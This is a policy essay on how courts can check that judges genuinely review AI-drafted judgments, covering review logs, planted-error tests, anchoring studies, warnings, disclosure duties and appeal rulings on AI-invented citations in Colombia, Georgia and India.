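Most drafting software could log how long a judge had a draft open. That record is most useful for showing when a judge could not have read the whole draft. At 250 words a minute, a 3,000-word judgment takes 12 minutes to read, so a judge who approved it after 40 seconds had time to read only about 170 words. The same 40 seconds would be enough to read a short order postponing a hearing.

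A long review time in the log proves much less, because the judge may have left the draft open during a phone call. The log can also be unfair to a judge who prints the draft and reads it on the train, because it may show that the judge approved the draft in seconds.

Edits show that somebody looked at the text, but not necessarily that they checked it. A judge can correct a dozen commas without noticing that the draft leaves out the homeowner's defence on price, and a correct draft may need no changes. Anyone who wants to appear to have reviewed a draft can ask a language model to reword a few sentences. A court could count only changes to a finding, a sum or an order, but the judge anchored by the suggested £30,000 for the roof made that kind of change too.

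Records of which sources a judge opened are more useful, because they relate to particular errors. If a draft relies on the homeowner's admission and nobody played that part of the recording, the judge probably hasn't checked who was speaking. An unopened case is weaker evidence, since a judge may know a leading case by heart. Opening a source also doesn't show that someone read the right part of it. The clerk who opened a real case on limitation missed the paragraph that decided the point. If staff learn that the court counts clicks, they can quickly open sources without reading them.

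These records are most useful together, as a reason to ask questions. If a judge approved a 3,000-word draft in 40 seconds, opened no sources and changed nothing, someone should ask why, though the judge may have a good explanation.

### Overrides and what they leave out

The ICO's *Human review*, part of a toolkit for organisations that use AI, recommends logging each override and the reasons for it. The reasons are more useful than the count, because the better and weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study overrode the tool about equally often.

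A log of overrides also leaves out most of a reviewer's work. If a careful reviewer accepts 98.4% of outputs, the log covers only the other 1.6%. Under the same toolkit, organisations should therefore record what reviewers considered in reaching their final decisions. In a court, the reasons in the judgment would normally be that record, but they are poor evidence of review if the AI wrote them.

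A court learns more from overrides when it breaks them down by type of case. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* includes a case study of recruitment software that labels candidates red, amber or green. A manager trained to review every score looks properly at the green candidates but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person made the final click. The green candidates may still get a real review.

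A judge could easily review contested and undefended claims differently. Suppose a judge gets 500 drafts of each kind, and 5% of each are wrong. The judge reads the contested ones carefully, catching 20 of the 25 errors, and signs the undefended ones unread. The overall acceptance rate is 98%, which looks normal, but the rate is 96% for contested claims and 100% for undefended ones, where all 25 errors got through.

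Judges who know that the court looks for overrides can reject a few drafts in unimportant cases to produce some. This is harmless if they only reword an order, but a judge who changes a correct result to improve a statistic wrongs one of the parties.

A check is harder to game if a second judge rereads a random sample of approved drafts without knowing who approved them. About 1% of approved drafts are still wrong when reviewers read all 1,000 drafts carefully, compared with 4.6% when they skim. A sample of 300 would therefore contain about three wrong drafts after careful reading and 14 after skimming. The second judge would miss some of them too, and rereading the sample at 20 minutes a draft would take 100 hours.

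### Planted errors

A court can test whether judges catch errors by giving them practice files with errors it has added, since nobody knows for certain which real drafts are wrong. Trainers could take closed cases, remove the names, and add a false citation to one draft, drop a defence from another, and attribute an admission to the wrong speaker in a third. The practice files must stay separate from live work, or an error the judge missed could end up in a real judgment.

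The ICO's toolkit, which is for organisations in general, includes an optional "mystery shopping" exercise in which the organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to test whether their input is meaningful. A court would need to tell its judges that such exercises take place, even if it didn't tell them which files contained errors.

If a judge catches 20 of 25 planted errors, the detection rate is 80%. With so few errors, luck strongly affects the result, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 61% to 91%. At those rates, the judge would pass between about four and about 20 of the 50 wrong drafts in the example. Narrowing the interval to five points either way would take nearly 250 planted errors.

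A test with 25 errors is therefore too crude to rank judges, since the difference between catching 20 and catching 17 could easily be chance. But it can identify a judge who is barely reading. A judge who caught only five would have a confidence interval of about 9% to 39%, well below that of a judge who caught 20.

The kinds of errors in a test matter as much as the number. A judge who finds 25 invented citations by looking them up hasn't shown that they would notice an omitted argument. Some drafts must also be correct, because otherwise a judge could score 100% by rejecting everything. The court should count how many good drafts each judge rejects as well as how many bad ones.

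Judges who expect planted errors read more carefully, so errors should ideally be as rare in practice files as in real work. But at an error rate of 2%, a test would need 1,250 files to include 25 errors, and reading them would take about 417 hours. Courts could come closer to normal working conditions by spreading a few practice files over several months, so that judges read them during an ordinary week.

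Judges could beat the test by comparing notes or by asking another AI tool to find the mistakes in the file. Using a second tool isn't cheating if the judge does the same with real drafts, and the test should then measure the judge and the tool together. Similarly, if a clerk always checks citations before the judge sees a draft, the court should test the judge and clerk together, though it will also want to know what the judge catches alone.

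### When a fast approval is reasonable

The ICO's criteria set no minimum time for a review. The draft guidance gives the example of an employer whose clocking-in system flags a worker as repeatedly late. The HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement, even though checking a few clock times might take only a minute.

Reviewing a draft may take only a small part of the time a judge spends on a case. After a five-hour trial about a roof, a judge might decide that the builder should get £20,000 and tell the software to write a one-page order. Checking the names, the sum and the payment date could take 40 seconds, and the log would show only that time. In an undefended claim there may have been no hearing, and the same 40 seconds would then be the judge's only contact with the case.

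Fast approval is also easier to justify when the tool is rarely wrong. The review time per error caught is t ÷ (e × d), where t is the time per draft. If only one draft in 1,000 is wrong, instead of the 50 in the earlier example, catching one error takes about 417 hours of careful reading instead of about eight. A court might well spend that long to prevent a wrongful eviction, but not to correct a misspelled street name.

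Under the legal tests, a significant decision that nobody properly considered is still solely automated, however reliable the tool is. Preventing errors isn't the only good reason for this. A homeowner who loses £40,000 is entitled to have a judge consider the defence, even if the tool was right in 999 other cases.

### Monitoring judges

All of these measures except practice files and rereading depend on records of how judges work. A log of which cases a judge opened, and in what order, can reveal an argument the judge tried and then abandoned. Courts traditionally keep deliberations secret so that judges can change their minds without having to explain themselves to anyone.

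It also matters who holds the records. In England and Wales, HMCTS, an agency of the Ministry of Justice, runs the courts' computer systems. The government is a party to many cases, and it should not be able to find out which judges take longest over claims against it.

Even well-meant use of the figures could affect decisions. If a court president praises judges for overriding the software, a judge with a close bail case has a personal reason to depart from its recommendation. Praise for speed gives the judge a reason to accept it. In both cases, the defendant's liberty depends partly on the judge's statistics.

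The legal tests depend on what the reviewer actually did. Without records, a court cannot show that its judges review drafts or discover that they have stopped, and the public would have to trust that the review happens. That is the difficulty with having no monitoring at all, which judges could reasonably prefer.

Pooling the results of practice files would avoid much of the conflict. If 40 judges each review files containing 25 planted errors and together catch 800 of the 1,000, the confidence interval for the group's detection rate is about 77% to 82%, or somewhat wider if the judges differ a lot in skill. That is precise enough to decide whether the court is using the tool safely. Each judge could see their own score privately, and the court would publish only the total.

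A pooled figure can hide a judge who approves everything unread. If 39 judges each catch 82% of the errors and one catches none, the group still scores 80%. The ICO's toolkit calls for a way to re-review decisions in case there is "one rogue human reviewer". In a court, a small panel of judges could be allowed to examine a colleague's records, but only for a specific reason, such as a series of errors found on appeal. Ministers and anyone who decides on promotions would have no access.

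Registry staff do not have judicial independence, so their managers can check their work as they would in any office. Law clerks are a harder case because a manager who went through a clerk's searches to see whether the clerk had checked the citations might also learn which way the judge was leaning, weeks before the judgment.

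## Ways to make reviewers catch more errors

If a court tests its judges with planted errors and finds that they miss too many, it can change when judges see the AI's answer, what information they see with it, and how many answers they check in a day. Researchers have tested several such changes, mostly on students and members of the public.

A useful intervention makes reviewers accept wrong advice less often (over-reliance) without making them reject correct advice much more often (under-reliance). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure people's reliance on AI, distinguishes between these two errors.

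### Deciding before seeing the draft

People who reach their own answer before seeing the AI's have something to compare it with. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this idea in two online experiments with members of the public (*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 2024).

In the first study, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. One group saw the system's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment, while the other group judged each case before seeing the rating.

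In the third case, the AI's rating was wrong. Of the 74 people who judged the case before seeing the rating, 49 (66%) were right, compared with 37% of those who saw the rating first. After the first group saw the rating, the number who were right fell to 32 (43%). When the second group confirmed or changed the rating, 34% were right. The gap between 43% and 34% could be due to chance.

Few people accepted the wrong rating outright, but many seem to have anchored on it. Of the 92 who saw it and answered wrongly, 67 chose "medium", halfway between the witnesses' evidence and the software's rating.

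In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers judged guilt on a scale from 0 to 100 in nine cases, three of which had wrong ratings. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who judged before seeing the wrong rating put guilt at 18 on average, compared with 28 for those who had already seen it. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 for those who judged first and 71 for the others. But once both groups had seen the ratings, 31% of those who judged first and 30% of the others got all three of these cases right.

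Two earlier experiments that Agudo and colleagues describe gave more support to having people decide before they see an algorithm's output. In one, people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested, and they were most accurate when they made one prediction before seeing the algorithm's and another afterwards. In the other, about carbohydrates in food, people who answered first were less swayed by wrong advice. Together, the experiments support having reviewers decide first, but not relying on that alone.

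None of these people were judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list anchoring among the biases found in studies of jurors and professional judges, so legal training probably doesn't remove the problem. But expertise may reduce it. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, tutors followed wrong AI suggestions less often than online participants did.

A judge who receives an AI draft can decide first by reading the file and writing down a result, with a line on each disputed point, before opening the draft. If the judge would have read the file anyway, only the note takes extra time. At three minutes each, notes for 20 drafts a week take an hour. If the draft was supposed to spare the judge from reading the file, the reading adds another five hours a week at 15 minutes a file. If the court can't spare that time, its drafting tool was saving time by replacing the reading.

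A judge who has written "£20,000" may still move to £25,000 after reading a fluent draft that argues for £30,000, much as the participants moved to "medium". The court could keep the judge's original note and require the judge to justify any change by citing the evidence, not the draft. That seems sensible, but these experiments did not test it.

Software could also withhold its answer in some cases. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, found that people made better decisions when an algorithm advised them only where its advice was likely to help than when it always advised them. A court's software could compare its draft with the judge's note and show the draft's result only if the two differ. Agudo and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which the AI gives a second opinion and a third person examines disagreements.

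### Warnings

The best-known court warning comes from *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis challenged his sentence because the judge had considered a score from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates the risk of reoffending. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges go on considering such scores, but required a written warning in any presentence report that contains one. According to the opinion, which California Courts (2024) reproduce, the warning must tell the judge that:

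- the company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating;
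- its developers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The report must also state that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The court wanted the warnings to change with the evidence, so a validation study in Wisconsin could make one of them unnecessary.

A judge would struggle to apply this list to a particular defendant. The third warning raises the possibility of racial bias without giving its size, so the judge can't tell whether to treat a score of eight as a seven or a four.

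*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the Wisconsin warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, using 50 past cases whose outcomes were known. According to Max Planck Law's summary, the warnings changed people's estimates of the risk and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. The warnings also did not make people better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years. Putting the warnings in plainer language and adding that the software was not very accurate made essentially no difference.

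Warnings worked better in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). In the first of three experiments, 175 university students judged whether patients had an invented disease by deciding whether pictures of their cells showed more dark or light cells. An AI system labelled each picture, and it mislabelled all ten pictures of one type. Students who knew nothing about its accuracy got 29% of those ten wrong, compared with 20% for students told that the AI was right 80% of the time and 13% for students told that it was wrong 20% of the time. The two messages contain the same information, and the difference between those two groups could be chance. The clearest difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the uninformed group, and it appeared only in the later pictures.

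A general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes also helped. In the second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, the warning cut errors on the mislabelled pictures from about 30% to 17%. In the third experiment, people who got the warning and the AI's labels still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

The warnings probably changed decisions in only one of the two studies because the tasks differed. A suspicious student could look at the cells again and see the answer, but a suspicious juror could not tell from a file whether a defendant would reoffend. If this explanation is right, warning judges about invented citations, which they can look up, should help more than warning them about risk scores. The effect may still fade, since judges would see the same warning for years and the second experiment took about 14 minutes.

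Training could go further than a warning. Gulyamov (2026), in *Превентивная психологическая подготовка судей к внедрению систем искусственного интеллекта*, proposes a course for judges in Uzbekistan that first covers the risks of automation bias, then gives them practice evaluating AI recommendations, and finally helps them form lasting habits. Gulyamov does not test the course, and the trial in Pakistan did not measure whether training helped judges catch wrong answers.

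### Explanations, sources and questions

An AI's explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive to a reviewer. In *AI Knows Best?*, written reasoning from the AI made people more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Highlighting the relevant text had no significant effect.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how the format of advice affects reliance, shows why a court could overlook this harm. The AI in the experiment was right 75% of the time. Let x be the share of its correct advice that people follow and y the share of its wrong advice that they override. Then:

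accuracy = 0.75x + 0.25y

Changing the level of detail and adding explanations changed how often people agreed with the AI, but not how well they told correct advice from wrong advice. Between the two ends of the range, the share of wrong advice that people overrode fell by 0.88 points for every point that the share of correct advice they followed rose. So if a new format makes people follow 10 points more of the correct advice, they override 8.8 points less of the wrong advice. Overall accuracy still rises by 5.3 points (7.5 gained on correct advice minus 2.2 lost on wrong advice), because most of the advice is correct. A court that measured only accuracy would adopt the format and miss more of the AI's errors than before.

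Links to sources have worked better than explanations. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which sources helped people reject a language model's wrong answers, while explanations made people rely more on its answers. Both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

The test closest to court work concerns default judgments, which a court gives when the defendant hasn't replied. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with judges and court attorneys in Los Angeles to build an assistant for reviewing claims by companies that buy unpaid debts. For each legal requirement, a language model picks out quotations from the file, and the software discards any it can't find in the original documents. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with an explanation and links to the highlighted pages.

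The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were correct about 5 percentage points more often, averaged across the requirements, and took 26% less time.

Much of that gain came from fewer false alarms. Eleven of the reviewed cases had defects that should have stopped the judgment altogether. Students without the assistant rejected eight of them, and students with it rejected nine. But students with the assistant wrongly rejected only 9% of sound cases on these grounds, compared with 18% for students without it. The assistant helped more with catching another kind of error, where a company's request for judgment asked for more money than its original claim. Unaided students caught 11 of these 18 errors, and aided students caught 17.

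Students who had the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they accepted some that students without it avoided. The trial can't show how much the links contributed, because no group saw the recommendations without links.

Worledge and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints with different kinds of AI help. Highlighting cut the time they took by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

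Links and highlights don't help the judge notice what a draft leaves out, such as the homeowner's defence on price. The Los Angeles assistant partly avoids this problem because it works through a fixed list of requirements, so a missing document shows up as a requirement with nothing to support it. For a contested claim, somebody first has to make such a list from the claim and the defence.

Questions can also help reviewers catch errors. *Is That Clear?* reports that questions written to make people reason about an AI's answer helped them spot flawed claims. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that combining explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved decisions in a study on predicting diabetes. These studies come from outside the courts, but courts could easily copy the technique. Instead of "Have you reviewed this draft?", which a judge can answer with a click,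 a form could ask "What did the homeowner say about the price, and where?", which prompts the judge to check the file.

*Is That Clear?* notes that measures encouraging users to deliberate can reduce over-reliance on AI, even though users rate them less favourably. A court that chooses software by asking judges which version they prefer may therefore choose the one that leads them to miss more errors.

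### Reasons for agreeing

Loomis also requires judges to explain which factors, apart from the score, independently support the sentence. Abrahamson went further in a concurring opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* and wrote that a judge who considers such a tool must set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. Both requirements apply whether or not the judge agrees with the score.

Under Kentucky's bail system, judges had to give a reason only when they rejected a recommendation. Agreeing therefore took less work, and it also protected judges from blame, as Albright describes. Neither advantage has anything to do with the case. Asking judges for a one-sentence reason whether they agree or disagree would make the work equal. This suggestion is based on judges' incentives rather than on an experiment.

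Reasons written afterwards have limits, as Loomis's case illustrates. The sentencing judge had told him that his history and the risk tools suggested an extremely high risk of reoffending. At a later hearing, the judge said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without the score, and the Supreme Court accepted this. That may be true, but a judge anchored by the score could honestly say the same thing. Only a note written before the judge saw the score could help show whether it had affected the sentence.

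A useful reason for agreeing with a draft is specific enough for somebody else to check. A reviewer could write "I have considered the draft and agree" in any case, but somebody else can check "The homeowner accepted the price in the email of 3 March" by looking for the email.

### A second reader

Prison officials in Catalonia use RisCanvi, software that rates inmates' risk of reoffending. Agudo and colleagues report that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the people it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. A second person must validate any change an official makes to a rating. This rule may not be why officials agree so often, but it puts the extra check in the wrong place, because it doesn't require a second person to review an incorrect rating that the official confirms.

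A second reader adds most when reading independently. To establish the right answers for their trial, Worledge and colleagues had law students apply written guidelines to 188 cases, with three students reading each case separately. Pairs of students initially agreed 88% of the time on whether the company had proved the date of the last payment and sued in time. In about one case in eight, comparing two readings revealed a doubt that a single reader would have missed. Because a disagreement didn't show who was right, the researchers needed a third reader and settled the answers by majority.

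These readers spent about 14 minutes on each case, so a second reading of every case would take a lot of time. A court could instead give the second reader a random sample, plus every case in which the judge changed a provisional result after seeing the draft. The second reader should get the file without the draft or the judge's note, since either could anchor their judgment.

### Time and workload

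Worledge and colleagues estimate that court attorneys in Los Angeles spend about four minutes on each request for a default judgment. The average file has about 55 pages, and the attorneys have over a dozen requirements to check, which leaves less than 20 seconds per requirement. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on the grounds the researchers examined, though six had defects serious enough to stop the judgment.

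Students without AI rejected far more bad cases. They had more time, ten minutes a case, but they also had a checklist and knew they were in a study, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time.

The court handles up to 30,000 such requests a year, so as a rough estimate, spending ten minutes on each instead of four would take another 3,000 hours. The researchers' audit found defects that should have prevented judgment in 4% of cases, which would be 1,200 a year. If staff caught eight in every 11, as the unaided students did, they would stop about 870 wrongful judgments, or one for every three and a half extra hours. If they also shared the students' false alarm rate, they would wrongly reject more than 5,000 sound claims, which someone would have to review again.

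A workload limit is easier to justify when combined with better tools and checklists than on its own. The court could time careful reviews of a few dozen files and use the results to cap the number of drafts a judge reviews per day. Without a cap, judges will probably skip the slowest steps first, including reading the file before the draft.

### A protocol for one small-claims order

Suppose the builder claims £6,000 for a small roofing job. The homeowner says the agreed price was £5,000 and that fixing a leak cost £800. After a short hearing, an AI tool drafts an order for the full £6,000. The protocol below combines the measures above. Its times are guesses that a court would need to test.

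| Step | Minutes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A clerk checks that the software received the claim, the defence and any amendments | 2 | Judgment |
| 2. The judge reads the file and writes down a result, with a line on each disputed point, before opening the draft | 13 | Evidence from members of the public that this protects the first judgment, but mixed evidence on the final one |
| 3. The judge opens the draft and follows the link behind every finding that affects the sum | 5 | Evidence from law students, though not on links alone |
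| 4. The judge answers a question: what is the losing side's best point, and where does the draft deal with it? | 2 | Evidence from other fields that such questions help |
| 5. Where the draft and the note differ, the judge goes back to the evidence and changes the note only because of something found there | 3 | Judgment |
| 6. The judge writes one checkable sentence of reasons, whether agreeing or overriding | 2 | Judgment |
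| 7. A second reader decides from the file alone if the judge's result changed after step 2, and in a random one case in 20 | 13 | Judgment, supported by how often independent readers disagree |

In step 2, the judge believes the homeowner on both points and writes "£5,000 agreed, less £800, pay £4,200". The draft says £6,000, based on an admission by the homeowner. In step 3, the judge follows the draft's link to a transcript line that attributes "We agreed on six thousand" to the homeowner, plays ten seconds of the recording, and hears the builder's voice. In step 4, the judge finds that the draft also never mentions the leak, which is the homeowner's best remaining point.

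The judge keeps the figure at £4,200 and notes that the recording contradicts the transcript on who named the price. The result hasn't changed since step 2, so the case goes to a second reader only if it comes up in the random draw. If the judge had read the draft first, the false admission might well have decided the case, because it would have made the homeowner look dishonest about the leak too.

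The judge's own steps take 25 minutes, so a judge can complete about 14 such orders in a six-hour day. If the homeowner had never replied to the claim, the judge would have no disputed points to note in step 2 and would instead work through a fixed list, as the students did: whether the file contains the contract, whether the sum matches the original claim, and whether the builder sued in time.

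## Disclosure, appeal and discipline when review fails

Suppose the judge in the £6,000 roofing claim signs the AI draft without playing the recording. The homeowner then receives an order based on an admission that the builder, not the homeowner, made. To correct it, the homeowner has to find out what went wrong and convince another court that it matters before the time to appeal runs out. Disciplining the judge would not cancel the order, though it might prevent another like it.

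### What courts must tell the parties

A party can look up a false citation without knowing that AI produced it, because the citation is printed in the judgment. An AI summary that omits a defence usually stays in the judge's chambers, so disclosure matters most for such errors.

Regulation 43 of the Supreme Court of India's draft would require courts to tell the parties when an AI tool "materially assists" with case management, document analysis or judicial administration in a way that may affect their proceedings. The duty covers every use the draft permits, including research and transcription. The draft does not define "materially". A fee calculator presumably falls below the threshold and a summary of the defence above it, but it is unclear whether a search counts if the judge read the results and rejected them. The court itself decides whether the assistance was material, and a judge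 anchored by a tool's output may not notice its influence.

Another clause of the same regulation requires courts to declare "any Court-initiated AI use" on a set form, with no threshold. If the final version keeps both clauses, a cautious court will declare every use of AI, including the software that prepared the day's list.

The draft also requires courts to notify parties in a "timely" manner but sets no deadline. If the homeowner learns before judgment that software built the chronology, they can ask to see it and point out that a complaint about the leak is missing. After judgment, they can use that information only in an appeal.

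England and Wales rely instead on the judge's personal responsibility. The guidance from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary also covers clerks, assistants and legal advisers. Judges have no general duty to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. When asked about transparency, the minister, Levitt, pointed to the judiciary's guidance. The homeowner can read that guidance on how judges should use AI but may never learn whether AI was used in their own case by the judge.

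In August 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court required judges who use AI to tell the parties, in Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024). Judges must describe the tool's abilities and limits, and explain why they needed it and how they know how to use it. They must also disclose the data they used and its place in the decision, so that the parties have a real chance to contest the output. Seven weeks later, the council that runs the judiciary sent the ruling to court staff across the country in Consejo Superior de la Judicatura's *Circular PCSJC24-37* (2024).

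### Secret deliberations and needless challenges

The main objection to disclosure is that prompts can reveal a judge's thinking. A judge might ask a chatbot whether the price defence fails, read the answer and decide that the defence succeeds. If the builder could see the prompt, he would probably quote it on appeal as a sign of doubt. Courts generally don't show the parties a clerk's memo either. An Indian court could refuse to release prompts by citing the draft's ban on compromising the confidentiality of deliberations.

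This is a good argument against publishing prompts, but a weak one against naming the tool and its task. It hardly applies to a chronology or a summary of the file, which describes the parties' own evidence. The parties are the most likely to notice what is missing. A court could show them such documents before judgment and seal the prompts, which a higher court could open if a party gave a specific reason.

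Disclosure could also encourage pointless appeals. Suppose a court issues 1,000 judgments with the same sentence, "The court used AI", and 46 of them are wrong, as in the earlier example of judges who skim their drafts. If that sentence prompts 50 losing parties to appeal at random, only about two of the appeals will concern a wrong judgment. The winners will spend time and money defending the other 48. A more specific notice, such as "software prepared the chronology in paragraph 12 from the parties' emails", lets a party check the emails before paying for an appeal. That should reduce pointless appeals, depending on how litigants behave.

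### Three rulings on appeal

Higher courts in Colombia, the US state of Georgia and India have each dealt with a lower court's ruling that contained, or appeared to contain, AI-generated material. The cases are T-323 in Colombia, *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025) in the Court of Appeals of Georgia, and *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026) in the Supreme Court of India.

| | T-323 | Shahid | Gummadi |
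|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the problem | The judge disclosed using ChatGPT; two Constitutional Court judges and the Ombudsman pressed for a review | The wife, on appeal | The defendants, in the High Court |
| What the higher court held | The judge made the decision, but did not disclose or check enough | The order was defective on its face | High Court: the law was right, so the order was valid. Supreme Court: relying on fake cases would be misconduct |
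| What happened to the ruling | It remained valid, with changes in the child's favour | The court vacated it and ordered a new hearing | The High Court upheld it; the Supreme Court then blocked use of the disputed report while the case was pending |

In T-323, a mother wanted her son's health insurer to stop charging fees for his autism treatment and to pay for transport to therapy. The first judge ruled for her, and the insurer appealed. The second judge agreed with the first, then said he would use ChatGPT 3.5 to "extend the arguments" and copied four questions and its answers into the judgment. One question was whether courts should grant claims like this.

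The Corte Constitucional had to determine whether the judge or the chatbot had decided the case. It concluded that the judge had, because in his judgment he identified the rules and a precedent and applied them to the child before he mentioned ChatGPT. He also testified that he had decided before using it.

The order of a judgment's paragraphs is weak evidence that the judge decided before consulting the chatbot, since a judge who consulted it first could have written the same text. The sworn testimony and the first judge's similar result help, but a dated note written before the consultation would have been better evidence than either.

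The Constitutional Court still found that he had used the tool improperly. The judge wrote that he had checked ChatGPT's answers, but they attributed the fee exemption to a 2015 law that does not contain it. The court's staff also questioned ChatGPT and found that its answers varied with context, such as whether the user claimed to be a judge or a student. The court therefore considered the transcript of questions and answers only a partial disclosure. It added that judges should not ask an unspecialised tool how to resolve a case.

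In Shahid, a wife asked the trial court to reopen her divorce case, and the judge refused in an order that cited two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer had cited the same two cases in her own filing and appeared to have written the order, so the judge may never have used AI. A duty to disclose a court's own AI use might not have covered this. India's draft would at least require lawyers to declare any AI help with documents they submit.

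The Court of Appeals of Georgia made no finding about who or what had put the invented cases into the order, because it can't hear new evidence on disputed facts. Appeal courts there normally presume that the trial judge followed the law, especially if the appellant supplies no transcript, and the wife had supplied none. But the invented cases were enough to rebut that presumption, whatever their source. The court also imposed the maximum penalty of $2,500 on the husband's lawyer, whose appeal brief cited 11 more cases that were invented or irrelevant.

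The higher courts in Gummadi disagreed about what mattered. The trial judge admitted to the Andhra Pradesh High Court that the four citations came from an AI tool, and said they were used in good faith. According to Verdictum's *AI-Generated Fake Citations Won’t Vitiate Judicial Order If Legal Reasoning Is Sound*, the High Court upheld the order because it stated and applied the law correctly. The order concerned only a report on the property's physical features, which the defendants could still challenge at trial.

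The Supreme Court spoke of misconduct in February 2026 and was concerned with the process rather than the result. Yadav's *After trial judge cites AI-generated judgment, Supreme Court asks BCI* describes a later hearing at which the judges asked the Bar Council of India, which regulates lawyers, to set up an expert committee. They made the request orally, issued no formal direction and listed the case again for late May. Neither hearing settled whether the trial judge's order would stand.

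The High Court's approach spares both sides a second hearing that would probably end the same way. But it also lets a judge cite only nonexistent authorities and rely on a higher court to supply real ones later.

Colombia's Supreme Court used a better test in *STC17832-2025* (2025). A regional tribunal had ended a woman's debt claim because the case had been inactive for two years, relying on quotations it attributed to two real Supreme Court rulings. She argued that the tribunal had misapplied the law. The Supreme Court looked up the rulings and found that neither contained the quoted words. Since the tribunal's reasoning rested entirely on those quotations, the Supreme Court set the decision aside and gave the tribunal 48 hours to decide again. It did not find that AI was to blame, and held that judges must check their sources whether or not they use AI.

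An appeal court can apply this test with only the judgment and a law library, by removing the false material and checking whether the remaining reasons support the result. The test works less well for errors of fact, because a judgment based on a misattributed admission can look complete. The court would need the recording to find that error, and it would need both the summary and the file to find an omission in a summary.

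Sometimes that evidence comes to light by chance. In a criminal case in Cali, Colombia, the defence found a draft conviction in the digital file before the oral hearings had finished. Without that draft, the defence would have had no reason to suspect anything. El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* reports that the draft assessed the evidence, imposed 18 years in prison and showed signs of AI use. The Supreme Court upheld the accused's right to an impartial trial.

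### Disciplining judges

A New York bill would subject judges to discipline for recklessly using AI in their decisions (Queens Daily Eagle, *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors*, 2026). Under the bill, judges who recklessly include invented case law could face sanctions or referral for possible impeachment (Berg, *NY Bill Takes Aim At Judges' Use Of Fake AI Legal Authority*, 2026).

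Recklessness is a sensible threshold for discipline because it could separate a judge who looked up 30 cases and missed one false quotation from a judge who looked up none. But to prove recklessness, a disciplinary body needs some record of what the judge checked, and judges have good reasons to keep such records private. Everyone can see an invented case, but a judge who signs an unread draft full of genuine citations leaves no such evidence. Better software could therefore reduce complaints without making any judge read more carefully.

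Discipline can also discourage honesty. The Colombian judge published his questions to ChatGPT, and the Constitutional Court then spent more than a year examining his conduct, though it imposed no penalty. The trial judge in Andhra Pradesh admitted using AI, and the Supreme Court then spoke of misconduct. Judges who read about these cases may decide not to disclose their own use of AI. Disciplinary rules could counter this by treating concealment as more serious than an error that the judge promptly reports and helps to correct.

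India's draft has no specific penalties for judges and leaves their conduct to the Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct, a 2002 international code. If somebody breaks one of the draft's absolute bans, such as the ban on risk scoring, a committee of judges must inquire and can order remedies, including suspending the AI system. This process is a good response to a dangerous tool, but it won't help much when the tool works as intended and the judge has stopped reading the drafts it produces.

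### India's grievance procedure

Under regulation 52 of the draft, a party harmed by a prohibited use of AI could seek a remedy by applying to the court that used the tool. The court would hear the party and make whatever order it thought fit.

This would exclude many of the errors described so far, because transcription, research and summaries are permitted uses. The defendants in Gummadi would have had to argue that the trial judge reached the decision "solely" on AI-generated information, which the draft prohibits. The judge could reply that the legal principles were sound and the conclusion was the judge's own. A homeowner whose defence was left out of a summary would have the same difficulty, and would first have to discover that the summary existed.

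Sending the complaint back to the same court lets a court that already has the file and the logs correct an obvious mistake much faster than an appeal court could. But the draft does not require a different judge to hear the complaint, so the judge who approved the output might have to rule on whether relying on it was wrong. A final version could cover harm from any use of AI and give the complaint to another judge.

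The draft leaves other legal remedies open, including appeals. The Apex Body of judges and experts would also hear grievances about any use of AI. However, it could only recommend action, and the draft does not specify how a litigant would bring a complaint to it.

### Litigants without lawyers

Nearly all these remedies start with somebody noticing an error, which is harder without a lawyer. Joe Patrice, an editor at the legal news site Above the Law, raised this concern about Shahid. In a passage that Currier quotes, he warns of a poor litigant who can't spot a fake case and a busy judge who signs the other side's proposed order without checking it.

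False quotations from real cases are even harder to detect. Law and Other Things' *Phantom Precedents* points out that a reader has to read the whole judgment to be sure that the words are not there. It also reports that more than 85% of Indian litigation ends in the district courts, so most cases never reach a higher court that might check the quotations.

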